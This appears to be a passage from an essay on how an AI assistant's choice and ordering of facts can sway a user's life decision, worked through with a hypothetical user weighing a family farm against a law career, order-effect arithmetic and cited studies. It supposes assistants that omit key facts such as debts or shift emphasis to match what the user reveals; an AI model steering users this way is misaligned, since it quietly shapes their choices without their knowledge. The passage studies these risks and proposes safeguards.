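- A senator's aide has to recommend two or three health bills. A couple of the models mentioned the benefits of a politically unrewarding bill on pandemic preparedness, but only in passing.
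- An executive at OpenAI is about to divide computing power among teams that will all lobby for more. The models were too opinionated and too absorbed in the details of an attached document.
- A product manager at Monzo, a British bank, is restless and may want to start a company. The answers were acceptable, but the researcher wanted more about what lay behind the restlessness.

These are one person's judgements of a few answers after a couple of days' work, and the note calls its conclusions very tentative. Newer models may do better. But the pattern matters for Dana because an assistant that goes straight into a detailed comparison of the farm and the law treats them as the only options, and more detail won't reveal the third.

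The draft therefore meets the objection that an assistant may misread what the user is choosing between. But the assistant's values still affect the selection, because the assistant is supposed to have a view of what is good for the user and for society. In the career scenario, the researcher reasonably wanted the models to mention doing good for the world as a possible motive, but another researcher might have wanted them to mention family. Marking the point as separate at least alerts the user to it.

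As a rule of thumb, the draft also suggests that the assistant challenge the user when she would thank it for doing so, now or in hindsight. This works well for a warning about the debts, but less well for a challenge that changes what she wants, since she would then judge the challenge by her new desires.

### Putting the assistant's own view later

An assistant could also show Dana the farm's accounts before its summary of them. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, coming first made the most difference to negative AI summaries. Their estimates imply that a negative summary shown first moved people's attitudes by about 1.5 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.6 when it came second. For positive summaries, the figures were about 0.3 and 0.15. (People had already read the seller's description, so they may have had more room to become less enthusiastic.)

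Showing Dana the sources first would therefore reduce the influence of a gloomy or cheerful summary. But the assistant would still choose which sources to show, and Dana might not have time to read them.

Dana can also hold back her own view. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) advises academic researchers to ask a question before revealing which answer they favour, then reveal it and ask whether the analysis changes, and why. The article also suggests asking the same question in a personalized account and in a temporary one. If Dana's assistant stresses the debts until she mentions her childhood summers, and then stresses the evenings, she has learned that what she tells it can change what it emphasizes. But the second answer isn't necessarily worse, because the assistant may have needed that information to identify what mattered to her.

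### Four facts in 24 orders

None of these measures shows whether Dana's conclusion depends on the order in which she heard the facts. One way to find out is to imagine 24 copies of Dana, one for each possible order of the four facts (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24), and count how many end up wanting the farm.

Under the halfway rule used earlier, if she starts at 0 and the pulls (+1 for a farm fact, −1 for a city fact) are *p*₁ to *p*₄ in the order she hears them, she ends at

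*p*₁/16 + *p*₂/8 + *p*₃/4 + *p*₄/2

The last fact has a weight of 8/16 and the other three total 7/16, so the last fact always determines the result. A farm fact comes last in 12 of the 24 orders when there are two facts on each side, and in 18 when there are three farm facts and one city fact.

If each fact moves her only a fifth of the way, the weights become about 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20. When three facts favour the farm and the city fact comes last, she ends at 0.10 + 0.13 + 0.16 − 0.20 = +0.19. That is the worst order for the farm, so she wants the farm in all 24 orders.

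| Facts | How far each fact moves her | Orders in which she wants the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Two for the farm, two for the city | Halfway | 12 of 24 |
| Three for the farm, one for the city | Halfway | 18 of 24 |
| Two for the farm, two for the city | A fifth of the way | 12 of 24 |
| Three for the farm, one for the city | A fifth of the way | 24 of 24 |

If the count is 24, the order of the facts made no difference to which life Dana wanted, and the assistant can present them in whichever order is clearest. If the count is 12, the order determined which life she wanted, and the assistant should tell her so before she resigns.

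A count of 18 is harder to interpret. Under the halfway rule, it shows only that three of the four items on the list favour the farm, not that the farm is 75 per cent likely to be good for her. If the assistant listed the loan and its interest rate as two facts instead of one, there would be 120 orders and she would want the farm in 72 of them, or 60 per cent, even though she had learned nothing more. A theorist who counts only desires that survive every order would not count her desire for the farm in either case.

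Even a count of 24 can mislead, because Dana may not start at 0. Suppose she starts at +0.8, after a bad day at the office, and each fact moves her a fifth of the way. After four facts, about 41 per cent of her initial desire remains, adding roughly 0.33 to the result. Two facts on each side can pull her down by at most 0.13, so she wants the farm in all 24 orders even though the facts are evenly balanced. If she starts at −0.8, she wants it in none. The test should therefore include good days as well as bad ones, since otherwise it may show only that her initial desire is hard to change.

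The test also can't detect omitted facts. Four facts could support the farm whatever order they're presented in because the assistant left out the debts. And the test doesn't show whether the facts are true or the assistant's forecasts are accurate, which requires the separate test described earlier.

### Who could take the test?

Dana can't go through 24 fresh reflections unless she forgets each one before beginning the next, which brings back the amnesia model that Sobel criticised. Somebody else could write down each verdict, so she wouldn't need to remember them all to count them. But if the count were 18 to 6, she would have to decide how seriously to take the 6. She would be judging reflections she had only read about and no longer remembered, in whatever mood the last one had left her.

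The assistant could run the test on a model of Dana instead, but language models are also sensitive to how information is presented. If the simulated Dana changed her mind when the order changed, the cause might be the model's sensitivity rather than Dana's. The assistant can more easily test itself by drafting its recommendation 24 times with the facts in different orders. This would detect some of its own sensitivity to order, but none of Dana's. If the recommendation changes, the assistant should not present any one version as settled.

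Researchers could also recruit many people who resemble Dana and have each of them hear the facts once. Suppose they recruit 240 lawyers with family farms, assign ten to each of the 24 orders, and find that 180 want the farm. They can't tell from the total alone whether the order affected the answers. If about three quarters want the farm in every order, the lawyers probably differ from one another and the order has little effect. If everyone wants it in 18 of the orders and nobody does in the other six, the order determined their answers.

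A smaller design may be enough for some purposes. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) studied how to order the explanations that accompany recommendations, comparing four ways of organising them across four situations. Each of the 122 participants saw every situation and every way of organising once. To spread these evenly, the researchers used 16 schedules, including rotations that put each situation in every position. They note that this didn't balance every possible effect of one item on the next.

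Rotating Dana's four facts would require only four orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each fact comes last once, so under the halfway rule they give the same proportions as all 24 orders. But B comes directly after A in three of the four and never directly before it. If hearing about the loan changes how people respond to the fact about the winter, this design could miss that effect.

Even a complete test on similar people may not settle Dana's case. Suppose the test uses only two facts, one favouring each side, and half of the lawyers always go by the first fact they hear and half by the last. Each order would then split the lawyers evenly, so the order would seem to have no effect even though it had decided every lawyer's choice. Using four facts would help to expose this, because in some orders the first and last facts favour the same side. Researchers would still not know whether Dana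 goes by the first fact or the last.

### When the user has little time

Every safeguard takes attention that Dana could have given to the facts. If she has time to read four facts, and a note about what the assistant left out takes as long to read as one of them, she can read only three facts and the note. Reading four facts twice, in different orders, takes as long as reading eight facts once. Since only ten were relevant in the earlier example, she would probably do better to read eight of them once. Reading four facts in all 24 orders would mean reading 96 items, which is too many to read before phoning her parents.

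Forethought suggests matching such interruptions to the stakes and to how receptive the user is. An assistant that questioned the framing of every request would be tiresome, and people might stop using it or stop reading its warnings. It can leave out the alternatives when someone is choosing a film. For Dana, who has until the end of spring, a few extra minutes matter little compared with ten years on a farm she might not have wanted. But an impatient user may also be making a serious mistake, so impatience on Dana's part would be a poor reason to leave out the debts.

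A reasonable compromise is to give the facts once, name the main topics left out, and offer to present the facts in a different order if the choice looks close. For example, the assistant could tell Dana that it has not covered her friends in the city or the chance of living without rent. This is brief, and she can ask about whichever topic she wants. But the assistant is still selecting which topics to name, and a word like "debts" may affect her as soon as she reads it. The assistant also can't list topics it never thought of, which might include teaching law.
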